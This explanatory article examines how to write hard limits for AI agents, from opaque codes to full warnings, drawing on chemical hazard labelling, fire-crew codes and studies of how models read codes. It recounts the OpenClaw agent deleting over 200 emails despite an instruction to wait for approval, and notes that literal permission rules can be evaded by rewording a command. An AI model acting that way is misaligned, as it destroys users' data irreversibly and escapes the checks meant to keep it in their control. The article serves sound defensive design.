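# Short Codes and Full Warnings: How to Tell AI Agents What They Must Not Do

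## What a hard limit is and the ways it can be written

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as search a mailbox, edit a file or run a command, often over many steps and without a person watching each one. A hard limit is a rule the agent must never break, even if breaking it would help with the task, such as "Never delete an email without the user's approval." The people who build and run agents write these rules in very different forms, from a three-character code to a paragraph with reasons and exceptions. Few experiments compare the forms directly, and the best choice depends partly on whether a language model or an ordinary program has to act on the rule.

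### How an agent gets from text to action

Without tools, a language model can only respond with text, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says of the company's coding agent. Even with tools, the model runs nothing itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model emits a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, and an application runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation for the model to read before its next request. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools. The application that runs the operations is the host. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, the host also enforces security policy, handles user consent and keeps the full conversation history.

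Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox, and the model emits a request to call `delete_email` on a message. The message is deleted only when the host passes the call on and the mail server carries it out. A limit can therefore be placed in the text that shapes which requests the model makes, or in the host's code that runs between the request and the deletion.

Much of that text reaches the model before the user's first message. The system prompt contains standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of the conversation, and the tool definitions are sent with it. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition has a name, a plain-language description, a schema for the inputs and optional annotations. The annotations are machine-readable fields, such as `destructiveHint`, that are mainly for the host. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows how the company's interface combines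 the tool definitions and the developer's system prompt into one prompt. A limit therefore reaches the model as text whether it is written in a tool description or in the system prompt.

The model never receives the code behind a tool. If `delete_email` skips the trash folder and permanently erases a message, the model has to learn this from the description or from the result of using the tool. Anthropic advises developers to write at least three or four sentences per tool, including caveats and when the model should not use it. This advice is about getting tools to work well, and it doesn't establish that a longer description makes a model more likely to obey a prohibition.

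### Tokens

A tokenizer cuts text into numbered chunks called tokens, and the model works on the numbers rather than on individual letters. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough average of four English characters per token. A capital letter or a leading space can change how the text is split. Common words tend to have their own token, while the tokenizer splits rarer strings into pieces. For this reason, according to Anthropic's beginners' lesson *Tokens*, a 100-character web address uses more tokens than a 100-character sentence.

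The number of tokens in a label also depends on the model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, ran one system prompt through Anthropic's token counter and got 5,039 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7,335 for Opus 4.7.

The main argument for short codes is that they save tokens. Tokens cost money and take up room in the context window, the text that a model can refer back to. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares this window to working memory. OpenAI's *Counting tokens* notes that tool definitions count towards the token total too.

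### What makes a limit hard

Internet standards have had terms for this for decades. *RFC 2119*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines MUST NOT as an "absolute prohibition" and uses SHOULD where someone may have valid reasons to depart from an item in particular circumstances. "Keep the inbox under fifty messages" is a SHOULD, so an agent may weigh it against other things the user wants. It may not weigh the deletion rule against anything, including a tidy inbox.

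A hard limit can still be changed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction, whether from OpenAI, a developer or a user, has an authority level, which settles conflicts between instructions. That ranking determines who may change a rule. A mailbox owner ranks below the developer but can lift the deletion rule by giving approval, and the rule remains hard for the agent until the owner does so.

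Scores also have to be read differently for hard limits than for preferences. The usual measure is the compliance rate, the share of checks in which the agent respected the limit. A rate of 99 percent is excellent for a preference, but it can still make at least one violation of a hard limit likely. If an agent handles 200 messages and has a 99 percent chance of respecting the limit on each, independently of the others, its chance of getting through all 200 without a violation is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. Real failures probably cluster, so this figure is only an illustration.

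A required output format, such as "Reply in JSON", differs from a hard limit because it tells the model what to produce. If the output is wrong, a program can reject it and request another try, but a deletion can't be rejected after it happens. An agent that does nothing also obeys every prohibition while failing every format rule, so a compliance rate for a hard limit means little unless the share of tasks completed is reported with it.

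Tests of instruction-following often mix format rules with limits. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected 707 instructions based on 50 real agent applications. The instructions averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, so an agent often has to keep track of a limit among many other constraints. The paper sorts constraints into formatting, semantic (content and style) and tool constraints. The tool category includes both using the correct parameter types, which is a format rule, and staying off the internet, which is a limit.

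No model in that test satisfied more than 46 percent of the tool constraints. Those models are far weaker than today's, and the score would be a poor measure of compliance with hard limits in any case, because it counts malformed calls together with forbidden ones. Qi and colleagues also scored conditional constraints, which apply only in certain circumstances, separately from plainly stated ones. Every model did worse on the conditional kind. The highest score was 42 percent on conditional constraints and 60 percent, from a different model, on plain ones. This result is relevant to the mail deletion rule, which is conditional because it includes the words "without the user's approval."

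### One limit, four wordings

A mail agent might have the job of reading an inbox and suggesting what to archive or delete, with a hard limit that it must delete nothing until the user approves. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave this job to an agent called OpenClaw, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), the agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. On Yue's main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails.

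Yue's wording was informal but hard to misread. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the instruction was lost during compaction, when the agent replaced its long session history with a shorter summary. If so, a better phrase might not have helped unless the summary kept it.

Here is the same limit in four forms.

| Form | Text | Characters |
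|---|---|---|
| Opaque code | `M07` | 3 |
| Tag | `NO_DELETE` | 9 |
| Sentence | Never delete an email without the user's approval. | 50 |
| Full warning | Never delete an email without the user's approval. This covers every folder and every way of deleting, including filters and emptying the trash. Deleted mail may be impossible to recover. Exception: you may discard drafts that you wrote yourself in this session. | 262 |

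Like the H225 on a drum of solvent, the code means nothing without a legend, the key that explains each code. The legend entry "M07: Never delete an email without the user's approval." is 55 characters long, five more than the sentence alone. If the limit appears *n* times, writing the sentence each time takes 50*n* characters, while using the code takes 55 + 3*n*, including the legend entry. The code therefore takes fewer characters only if the limit appears at least twice. This gives a developer a reason to use codes when attaching the same limit to thirty tools, but not when stating it once in a system prompt.

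The tag `NO_DELETE` is short partly because it omits the condition about approval. Read literally, it forbids the agent to delete a message even after the user has approved the deletion. `NO_DELETE_UNLESS_APPROVED` restores the condition and, at 25 characters, is still half the length of the sentence.

Unlike the bare sentence, the full warning specifies that emptying the trash counts as deleting, and it gives a reason. It also permits deleting unsent drafts, which the sentence leaves doubtful because a reader could argue either way about whether a draft is "an email".

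### Four differences at once

If agents given the full warning deleted fewer messages in an experiment than agents given `M07` with its legend, the explanation of the rule would be only one possible cause. The two versions also differ in length, structure, familiarity of vocabulary and amount of information, and any of these could account for the result. A longer passage may be harder to overlook, or the agents with the code may never have considered the trash folder because nothing they read mentioned it.

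A fair comparison changes one respect and holds the others still:

- For length, state the same facts in few words and in many.
- For structure, put the same words once in a bracketed header and once in a running sentence.
- For vocabulary, put `NO_DELETE_UNLESS_APPROVED` or a meaningless string of similar length in the same position, with the same legend for both.
- For information, compare the sentence plus a reason with the sentence plus filler of the same length.

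The last of these is awkward because every added fact adds words. Filler controls for the extra length only imperfectly, since irrelevant text may itself distract a model. Length also needs careful measurement, because two strings with the same number of characters may have different numbers of tokens.

The closest existing experiment is in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026), which compares three ways of writing the same sets of programming constraints: a header of tags such as `[L]TS [F]React` (use the language TypeScript and the framework React), a compact sentence version, and full numbered sentences. They averaged 122, 154 and 428 characters. All three had the same meaning, so the amount of information stayed fixed, but length, structure and vocabulary changed together, so the experiment only partly separates their effects. The header and the compact version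 are close in length, so comparing them comes near to isolating structure, although the header also abbreviates more heavily.

Tang's design leaves out both ends of the range, opaque codes like `M07` and warnings that give reasons. Each tag was built from recognizable words or abbreviations. The constraints concerned choices like which library to use, where a mistake means rewriting code.

In the same work, the headers cut the constraint text by 71 percent. Tang estimates that this would save about 3.5 percent of a 4,000-token prompt with 200 tokens of constraints. Tang also tried Classical Chinese, which looks very dense to a human reader, but it saved only 4.6 percent because the tokenizer had no efficient chunks for those characters. For most single-agent prompts, the savings look too small to justify much risk of misreading.

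### Two readers: the model and the program

A model has to interpret a limit such as `NO_DELETE`. It must decide whether moving a message to the trash counts, whether a filter that deletes next week's newsletters counts, and whether "get rid of the junk" was approval. Interpretation lets one sentence cover cases that its author never thought of, but the model can also reach the wrong conclusion, or reach the right one and fail to act on it. In the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic describes the instruction files that users write for the agent as "context, not enforced configuration", and warns that strict compliance is not guaranteed, particularly when instructions are vague or conflict.

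A program applies a rule by comparing each request with a pattern, then allowing the call, blocking it or asking the user. Claude Code has rules of this kind, and Anthropic states explicitly that the program enforces them, not the model. For the mail agent, an "ask" rule on `delete_email` would make the host request approval each time, however the model had understood its instructions. Adding a reason to the rule would not change what the program does, and the label `M07` would work as well as `NO_DELETE`, provided that a programmer had written the code that acts on it.

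Matching is weak because it is literal. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push`, which upload code to a shared repository. The same upload written as `git -C . push` gets past it. The Yue incident suggests that the same problem could arise with email. In the screenshots that Willison (2026) describes, OpenClaw was running commands in a terminal, one of them under a comment about trashing everything older than a certain date. A host rule that matched only a tool named `delete_email` would have missed all of these commands.

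Many agents have both readers, but the standards don't require a host to use the second. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, with a SHOULD rather than a MUST, that a human always be able to deny a tool call.

For a written limit to work, the model must understand it as intended and still follow it when deleting something would help, possibly hours into a session. When a program checks the limit, its rule must match every call that would break the limit while letting harmless ones through, and the host must act on a match.

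## How hazard labels for people combine codes and sentences

Chemical regulators have already had to decide when a short code can stand in for a written warning. The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), a United Nations scheme that countries adopt into their own laws, gives each standard warning both a code and a sentence, and calls for the sentence to appear on the label. Someone opening a bottle of solvent usually has no key to the codes. British fire crews use a different code, two or three characters on the side of a tanker, and can act on it because they carry the key on a pocket card.

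### What is on a chemical label

A GHS label warns in four ways. The pictogram is a symbol, such as a flame, in a red-bordered diamond. The signal word is either "Danger" or "Warning". A hazard statement describes the hazard, such as "Highly flammable liquid and vapour" (code H225). A precautionary statement describes what to do about it, such as "Keep container tightly closed" (code P233). The tag `NO_DELETE` is like a precautionary statement alone, because it leaves out what could go wrong.

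The numbering scheme is in *Codification of Hazard Statements*, part of Annex 3 of the GHS. The first digit after the H gives the type of hazard (2 for physical, 3 for health, 4 for environmental). The other two digits are a serial number, with related hazards grouped together. The flammability codes, for example, start at 220. In a P-code, the first digit gives the type of advice (1 for general, 2 for prevention, 3 for response, 4 for storage, 5 for disposal). Someone who knows only this scheme can tell that H336 concerns health, but not that it means drowsiness or dizziness.

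Within a group, the numbers often run from more to less severe. H300 is "Fatal if swallowed", H301 is "Toxic if swallowed" and H302 is "Harmful if swallowed". A clerk who types H302 instead of H300 understates the danger of a deadly poison, and because H302 is also a valid code, readers can't tell from the code alone that it is wrong. A typing error in the sentence would more likely produce a misspelled word, which most readers can correct.

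### One substance in full

Acetone is a solvent found in nail polish remover. A European-style *Safety Data Sheet* (2021) for it lists three hazards: flammable liquid (H225), eye irritation (H319) and effects on specific organs after a single exposure (H336). PubChem's *GHS Classification (Rev.11, 2025) Summary*, a lookup table in a US government chemistry database, links each H-code to a signal word and a set of P-codes. The signal word is "Danger" for H225 and "Warning" for the other two. A label carries only the more serious signal word, so acetone gets "Danger".

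| Part of the label | Content | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Pictograms | Flame; exclamation mark | GHS02; GHS07 |
| Signal word | Danger | none |
| Hazard | Highly flammable liquid and vapour | H225 |
| Hazard | Causes serious eye irritation | H319 |
| Hazard | May cause drowsiness or dizziness | H336 |
| Prevention | Keep container tightly closed | P233 |
| Response | If in eyes: rinse with water, take out contact lenses, keep rinsing (shortened) | P305 + P351 + P338 |
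| Storage | Store in a well-ventilated place. Keep cool | P403 + P235 |
| Disposal | Dispose of contents/container to … (the supplier completes the sentence) | P501 |

These are only some of acetone's precautions. PubChem's table lists 28 P-codes for acetone's three hazard statements, far too many for a small bottle, and the labeller or the national authority chooses which ones to use.

The eye instruction combines three codes that depend on each other. P305 is the condition "If in eyes", P351 is the instruction to rinse, and P338 covers contact lenses. P305 alone isn't an instruction, and P351 without P305 doesn't specify when to rinse. The tag `NO_DELETE` is incomplete in the same way because it leaves out the condition about approval.

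Safety organizations don't all give acetone the same codes. The Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety (CCOHS) lists only the statements about fire and serious eye irritation. *Acetone*, a card from the International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS), has the milder "Causes eye irritation" and warns of respiratory irritation instead of drowsiness. Experts can disagree about whether H319 applies to a substance even though a shared list defines what the code means.

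### Why the code may not replace the sentence

Under Annex 3, the codes are for reference and "should not be used to replace" the text of a statement. All the hazard statements that apply to a product should appear on its label, apart from listed exceptions. A supplier may print H225 next to the full statement, but a drum labelled only with H225 does not meet the standard. The rule for pictogram codes is stricter, since a 2013 United Nations amendment bars codes such as GHS02 from labels.

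The annex gives no reason for the rule, but committee records show what the codes were for. The United Nations' *Report of the Sub-Committee of Experts on Its Tenth Session* (2005) records that most experts wanted codes because they would make the statements easier to translate and help countries use the same ones. A working group led by the European chemical industry's trade association then drafted the scheme in the United Nations' *Codification of hazard and precautionary statements* (2006). The group split the precautions into single sentences so that translators would handle each only once and labellers could join them with plus signs. The codes therefore helped people who produce labels find the right sentence in each language. The same proposal already barred the codes from replacing the sentences.

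A code also can't hold everything the sentence does. H370 means "Causes damage to organs", but the supplier should name the organs if it knows them. P280 covers gloves, protective clothing and protection for the eyes, face or hearing, and the supplier picks what applies. P230 is "Keep diluted with ...", which is useless until someone names the liquid. A developer who wrote `M07` for "never delete mail from the protected folders" would have the same problem if each user protected different folders.

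The meaning of a code can also change between versions of the list. In the United Nations draft of May 2006, H301 meant "Fatal if swallowed", while in the current list it means "Toxic if swallowed". A reader with the wrong version would get the severity wrong. The present scheme guards against this by marking obsolete codes as deleted and keeping their numbers in the list. PubChem still shows their old meanings, marked obsolete, because people still use the codes. *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released*, a summary by the consultancy CIRS Group, dates the latest edition to September 2025 and lists P322 and P323 among its new codes. CIRS Group also reported that, by July 2026, a draft for the next edition was already revising more precautions.

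Sometimes an entire system of codes goes out of use. The IPCS card *Acetone* (1994) sums up the European labelling as "R: 11-36-66-67" and "S: 2-9-16-26", which are codes from the system Europe used before the GHS. Someone who learned only H-codes can't read them, but would still understand the phrase "highly flammable".

Two lists can also use the same code for different things. Transport rules already used P-codes for packing instructions, and the 2006 proposal listed 17 numbers that would overlap, including P301 and P501. The working group considered using S instead but kept P. It judged confusion unlikely because the two sets of codes didn't appear together in documents or at the point of use. That reasoning depends on keeping the codes apart, which an agent can't do if it reads tool descriptions from several suppliers in one context window.

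The GHS lets suppliers save space by cutting repetition. For example, a product may carry the statements "May cause an allergic skin reaction", "May cause genetic defects" and "May cause cancer". The supplier may merge them into one sentence that uses "May cause" only once, as long as every hazard remains clear. The same method would merge two limits for a mail agent into "Never delete or forward an email without the user's approval." This is shorter than two sentences and needs no legend.

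Codes can appear without their sentences in the safety data sheet, the longer document that goes with a chemical. The acetone sheet lists bare H-codes in Section 3 and refers the reader to Section 16 for the full text. This is the closest match to giving an agent `M07` with a legend, because the reader has both the code and its meaning but has to connect them across several pages.

### A code for fire crews

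A fire crew at a crashed tanker has a few minutes to choose equipment and may not be able to get close. In Britain the vehicle displays an Emergency Action Code, also called a Hazchem code, with a hazard diamond and a four-digit UN number that identifies the substance. The National Chemical Emergency Centre's *Dangerous Goods Emergency Action Code List 2025* is the official key to these codes.

UN 1193 is ethyl methyl ketone, a close relative of acetone, which is UN 1090. The number alone is an opaque code, and a firefighter has to look it up. The action code for UN 1193 is 2YE, which a firefighter can turn directly into actions:

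- **2** means fine water spray. The scale runs from coarse spray (1) through fine spray and foam (3) to dry agents (4), where water must not touch the substance.
- **Y** means that the substance can react violently, that breathing apparatus and ordinary fire kit are enough, and that the crew should keep the spill out of drains.
- **E** means a possible danger to the public nearby. The crew should consider telling people to stay indoors with doors and windows shut.

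The middle letter encodes three yes-or-no facts: whether a violent reaction is possible, whether the crew needs liquid-tight suits, and whether to contain the spill or allow dilution. The scheme uses eight letters, one for each combination of these facts. The digit specifies a method, and a crew may safely use one with a higher number than the plate shows, but never a lower one.

The scheme also covers tankers with mixed loads. If a tanker carries three substances coded 3Y, 2S and 4WE, its plate shows 4WE. The plate has the highest digit and includes an E if any substance has one, and the other letters are combined using a chart. In effect, the chart keeps every precaution that at least one substance needs. A computer could combine the codes with simple logic, but combining three paragraphs of warnings would be much harder.

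Even this code omits some details. For UN 1193, the list puts a mark before the 2 to recommend alcohol-resistant foam, but the plate omits the mark, so the crew must get that detail from the list or from fire control. If there is a public hazard, NCEC tells incident commanders to consult an expert on the product. The code is enough for the first minutes, and after that responders rely on fuller information.

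American police officers and other emergency responders have long used ten-codes on the radio, such as "10-4" for "message received", but departments have given some of the same numbers different meanings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency therefore requires plain language when several agencies or jurisdictions respond to one incident, and from the 2006 fiscal year it made federal preparedness grants depend on following this rule. Departments may keep ten-codes for their own daily work. Hazchem codes are also terse and meant for trained people under pressure, but they have one official list, with a date from which everyone must stop using the old edition.

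### Grading severity with a single word

The American ANSI Z535 standards for safety signs define their signal words by what happens if nobody avoids the hazard:

| Signal word | Result if nobody avoids the hazard |
|---|---|
| DANGER | Death or serious injury will occur |
| WARNING | Death or serious injury could occur |
| CAUTION | Minor or moderate injury could occur |

DANGER and WARNING cover equally bad injuries and differ only in how certain the injury is. CAUTION covers lesser harm. Because the definitions refer to outcomes, a sign writer can check whether a word fits the hazard, which isn't possible with a word like "IMPORTANT".

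The GHS uses two signal words, "Danger" and "Warning", and assigns them by hazard category. In PubChem's table, a highly flammable liquid (H225) and a flammable one (H226) have the same pictogram and P-codes, so only the signal word and the word "highly" show which is worse. Another American scheme uses numbers. *Acetone*, a data sheet from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), rates the liquid 3 for flammability, 1 for health and 0 for instability, so a responder can see at a glance that fire is the main hazard. MCP's `destructiveHint` has a much smaller risk vocabulary, with only true and false.

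A severity word such as DANGER indicates how serious a harm is, so it can't replace MUST NOT, which marks an action as forbidden. A mail agent may be forbidden to do something fairly harmless, such as marking messages as read, simply because the user doesn't want it. If the developer labels both that rule and the deletion rule DANGER, the word no longer distinguishes permanent loss from a nuisance.

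### What people understand

People often misread warning symbols, even at work. *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards* tested 68 cleaners at four Tehran hospitals on 11 GHS signs in August 2022. Only the signs for flammable and harmful to the environment, both at 88 percent, reached the ANSI Z535.3 pass mark of 85 percent correct answers. The sign for acute toxicity got 78 percent, gas under pressure 38 percent and skin irritant 25 percent. Correct answers for the explosion sign ranged from 33 percent at one hospital to 100 percent at another, with fewer than 25 people in each group. The symbol was the same at every hospital, so the difference must come from the people or what they had learned.

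Poor training is a likely reason that workers misunderstand hazard symbols, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. The *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* describes a South African study in which workers who were regularly exposed to chemicals saw 12 warning symbols. Only three were understood by more than half of the workers: the skull and crossbones (81 percent), the flammable symbol (61 percent) and the explosive symbol (54 percent). The review suggests poor training as a cause, but many of the workers had received some safety training, and it was unclear whether this covered what the symbols mean.

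A survey of symbols on malaria tests, *Assessment of the knowledge of graphical symbols*, comes closer to a test of training. Participants in Cuba, who had recently taken a biosafety course, did best on the biological hazard sign, which is an abstract shape. People were not randomly assigned to the course, so other differences between the countries could explain the result. Some participants thought the symbol for "Do not reuse" meant "Do not give to children under two years old". They recognized that it was a prohibition but misunderstood what it prohibited, and an agent might misread a short tag in the same way.

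Pictures of forbidden actions seem especially hard to understand. In *Conveying Safety Messages on Agricultural Machinery*, 37 migrant farmworkers in Italy interpreted four pictorials. The best understood was the one about not driving a tractor on steep slopes, which 78 percent interpreted correctly. Only 16 percent understood the one about not working on a tractor's power take-off while the engine is running, a rule with a condition that is hard to fit into a small picture.

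In *Pictograms for safer medication handling by health care workers*, Polish nursing students saw that a symbol concerned electrolytes but missed that they were concentrated. The researchers expected that adding a hazard statement would fix this, but all of these studies tested symbols rather than H-codes or hazard sentences. They support the GHS practice of combining forms of warning but don't show how much the sentence adds.

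### What people do

People can understand a warning without obeying it, and the evidence that stronger wording helps is mixed. *Textual health warning labels on snus (Swedish moist snuff)* compared labels for a tobacco product using risk ratings from 1 to 9. Labels with "can" averaged 6.00 and a label with "will" averaged 6.03, which is no real difference. The label that named cancer averaged 6.22, against 6.01 for the others, but this gap was also within the range of chance. Yet when participants saw all the labels side by side, 73 percent picked the cancer warning as the most alarming, a clear preference that the separate ratings didn't support. Asking a language model which wording it would obey could be misleading in the same way.

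*Alcohol pictorial health warning labels* found that, compared with moderately severe warnings, highly severe ones made participants report more motivation to drink less, more avoidance of the warnings, and more reactance (the urge to resist being told what to do). Participants' sense of being personally at risk didn't change. The study relied on questionnaire answers and doesn't establish that anyone drank less.

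*When information security depends on font size* looked at decisions instead. When a security warning described a greater threat, the share of people who declined to go ahead rose by 21 percent if the warning was visually prominent and by 17 percent if it was less prominent. The difference between these increases was too small to show that prominence makes people more sensitive to the threat, but prominence did have its own effect on decisions. Changing threat and prominence together altered the behaviour of up to a third of users or slightly more, and the researchers concluded that design can matter at least as much as the threat.

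Commands also work better on some people than on others. Earlier research reviewed in *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* found that older adults were more likely to react badly to an authoritative tone. None of these experiments compared compliance with DANGER and WARNING while keeping everything else the same. The ANSI words are well defined, but we can't tell from these results how much the choice of word affects compliance.

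### What could carry over to a language model

All of these readers were people, so any lesson for agents is an inference. The most plausible lesson is that the legend in a model's context must fully explain a developer's private codes. A firefighter can use 2YE because of training and a card that matches the official list, but a model has no training on a private code such as `M07`. Public codes such as H225 may be different, since models may already know them. Developers can at least apply what the GHS committee learned by never giving a retired code a new meaning, marking which edition is in force, and keeping codes from different suppliers distinct, for example with `MAIL-07` in place of `M07`.

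Graded severity could also work for AI agents, if each grade is defined and the top one is rarely used. A model can learn the consequences from "DANGER: will cause permanent loss", whatever effect the capital letters have. Hazchem's rule for mistakes, which lets a crew move up the scale but not down, may be just as useful. An agent that is unsure whether a message is protected could similarly treat it as protected.

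Advice about colour, type size and eye level mostly doesn't apply to AI agents. *Children's Understanding of No Diving Warning Signs* recommends large red letters on white, placed close to the hazard, but a model that receives a rule as text gets neither the colour nor the size. The rule's position in the text might still matter, for reasons unrelated to eyesight. An emergency crew has no time to read a paragraph beside a burning tanker, but an agent can read a full warning using some tokens and a little processing time.

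When a limit contains the words "without the user's approval", a person has to read the host's request. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* cites research in which users grew annoyed with frequent spoken warnings and ignored them, especially after false alarms. Users could respond the same way to a mail agent that asks for approval 200 times in a morning. The developer should therefore make the request rare, prominent and specific about what will be lost.

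## Whether a model can read a code

A model that finds `M07` in a tool description can recall the code's meaning from its training, look it up in a legend elsewhere in its context, or guess it from any parts that look like words. The developer usually can't tell which the model did, because a tool call based on a wrong guess looks as normal as one based on the right meaning.

`M07` shows the danger. In the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of diagnosis codes, M07 is a group of joint diseases. Without the legend, a model might interpret the code that way, or might interpret M as "mail" because of the surrounding mail tools, and neither interpretation would stop it from deleting anything.

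### Recall from training

During training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. If H225 often appears next to "Highly flammable liquid and vapour", the model can learn to produce one from the other. It learns much less from pairs that rarely appear.

Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *From memorization to generalization*, asked three models to translate between biomedical terms and their codes. Genes make an especially useful test because each one has both an opaque ID and a readable symbol. The gene for tumor protein p53, for example, is HGNC:11998 and also TP53. GPT-4o did best of the three, with these percentages of exact matches:

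| Type of code | Example | Code to meaning | Meaning to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene symbol | TP53 | 89.8 | 98.7 |
| Gene Ontology number | GO:0005634 (nucleus) | 17.0 | 33.3 |
| Gene ID | HGNC:11998 | 0.3 | 8.5 |
| Human Phenotype Ontology number | HP:0001337 (tremor) | 0.0 | 8.8 |

GPT-4o could name a gene from its symbol nine times out of ten, but almost never from its ID. Readability is only part of the explanation, because the sampled gene symbols also appeared about 9,300 times each on average in a large archive of biomedical papers, while the gene IDs appeared about once.

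On every list, going from code to meaning was harder than going from meaning to code. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that this is because papers usually put the term before its code, so a model gets more practice at predicting codes from terms. An agent reading a coded limit has to go from code to meaning. H-codes may be easier to read, since safety data sheets often print the code before the sentence it stands for.

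There seems to be no published test of whether models know the H-codes, but there is some evidence for UN numbers. In *ChEmREF*, Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta (2025) asked six models to translate between common names and other labels, including UN numbers, for 100 chemicals from the guidebook that American emergency crews carry. GPT-4o had the best overall score, at 68.0 percent, and most models struggled to identify UN numbers. On average, the models did better when translating into common names than out of them, the opposite of the pattern with genes, but the average for translating into common names also includes translations from formulas and synonyms.

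*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) tested chemistry more broadly and found that the best models beat human chemists on average but still lacked many facts that chemists look up in databases. The H-codes that apply to acetone are facts of this kind. A model can probably recall the meaning of H225 more easily, because there are few H-codes and many data sheets repeat their meanings.

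Models can learn opaque codes if someone trains them on the list. According to *Memorize and Rank* (2025), GPT-2 large, a small model from 2019, gave the right definition for 98.6 percent of ICD-9 codes after such training, and larger models recalled the codes almost perfectly. But when Pericharla and colleagues trained a newer 8-billion-parameter model on 600 phenotype codes, it couldn't give the meaning of any of them, so the result must depend heavily on how the training is done.

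Today's models probably know public codes much better than GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. But even a better model can't recall that a private code like `M07` forbids deleting mail, because the developer made up that meaning.

### Old editions and wrong digits

A model can also recall a meaning that is out of date. In *Large Language Models for Drug Overdose Prediction from Longitudinal Medical Records*, Al Nahian, Delcher and colleagues (2025) had to search for codes from both the ninth edition of the ICD, such as 304.0, and the tenth, such as F11, to find patients with opioid or stimulant disorders. Those codes at least look different. A code like H301, whose meaning changed between an early GHS draft and the current list, is more dangerous because the code doesn't show which version the writer meant.

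A model also can't recall a code that first appeared after its training ended. A legend with an edition date solves both problems if the model follows the legend over what it remembers. A developer shouldn't reuse a public code such as H225 for a private rule, because the model might apply the public meaning instead.

A wrong digit can also turn one valid code into another, as when H300 becomes H302. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* lists transposed digits and nonexistent codes among the common mistakes. A program can catch a nonexistent code by checking the official list, but it can't catch a valid code used in the wrong place.

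Agents may introduce such errors when they copy rules into a summary or pass them to another agent. *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification* reports a test in which GPT-4o described patients' features from photographs and gave a code for each. Of its 117 terms, 57 percent had the wrong code and 34 percent weren't in the official list. Copying a code already in the context should be much easier than recalling one, but a single mistake could still replace one limit with another.

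Developers can guard against this by spacing their codes out. If the only valid codes are `M00`, `M11`, `M22` and so on through `M99`, any mistake in a single digit produces an invalid code, which the host can reject. This scheme allows only ten limits, but that is enough for many agents. A readable tag already has some protection against errors, since a misspelling like `NO_DELTE` is still easy to understand.

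### With a legend, and without one

If a legend is in the context, the model doesn't need to remember what the code means, but it does have to find the right entry and apply it. Most of the available tests measure the reverse task, going from a description to a code, but they give some idea of which errors a legend can fix.

Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, gave GPT-5 reports of 100 brain tumour operations and asked for the official German procedure codes. They compared several kinds of help:

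| Material supplied | Reports coded correctly | Hallucinated codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 105 |
| Official catalogue, 662 pages | 44 | 51 |
| Phrases that had led to each code before | 70 | 2 |
| Rules on when the common codes apply | 79 | 8 |
| All of these | 86 | 6 |

The catalogue halved the hallucinations but didn't increase the number of correct reports. Rules about when to use each code helped far more. This suggests that a legend entry for a limit should state what the limit forbids and when it applies. The entry for `M07` should specify whether emptying the trash counts as deleting.

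A similar pattern appears in *MetaHarmonizer*, where Claude Haiku 4.5 matched descriptions to terms from a standard biomedical vocabulary. Without a list of the terms, it chose the right one 54.9 percent of the time and made one up 34.5 percent of the time. With all 17,638 terms in the prompt, it made one up only 6.0 percent of the time, but its accuracy rose only to 63.7 percent. A purpose-built matching program reached 83.0 percent on the same vocabulary.

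These lists are far longer than the legend for a mail agent, which might have ten entries. A current model should easily find one entry among ten, so these error rates are poor estimates for a short legend.

A missing legend is more worrying. A developer may copy a tool description into a new project and forget the legend, or the agent may give a helper agent a list of codes without explaining them. A legend can also have gaps. According to *Advancing quantitative hazard banding using expanded probabilistic reference doses*, the European Union requires hazard statements beyond the GHS ones, such as EUH380 for chemicals that may disrupt human hormones. A legend copied from the United Nations list would have no entry for this code.

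A model may not detect that a code is missing from the legend. *Large language models as medical code selectors* cites research by Lee and Lindsey in which models couldn't distinguish fake medical codes from valid ones. Such a model may give an unknown code a plausible meaning and carry on. The developer can tell the agent to stop and ask whenever a code has no entry. This instruction should be next to the codes, because if it is in the legend, it will be missing whenever the legend is.

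### Guessing from readable parts

A model can understand the basic meaning of `NO_DELETE` without training or a legend because it already knows both words. The gene tests offer some support for this. After Pericharla and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 600 gene symbols, its answers went from wrong to right for 24.7 percent of the symbols left out of that training, compared with 0.5 percent or less for the opaque codes. Part of the gain may have come from learning to give names in the official form, since the test accepted only exact matches.

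How well a model can guess a tag's meaning depends on the tag's wording. `NO_EXT_SEND` could mean that the agent must not email people outside the company or must not send files with certain extensions. The first meaning is much more likely, and a strong model would probably choose it, but the developer could remove the doubt with `NO_EMAIL_OUTSIDE_COMPANY`. Making the tag clearer also makes it longer, as would adding the missing approval condition to `NO_DELETE`.

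Models also guess from the shape of a code, which is much less useful. *AI-Driven Dental Procedure Coding* found that models produced dental codes that looked valid but didn't exist.

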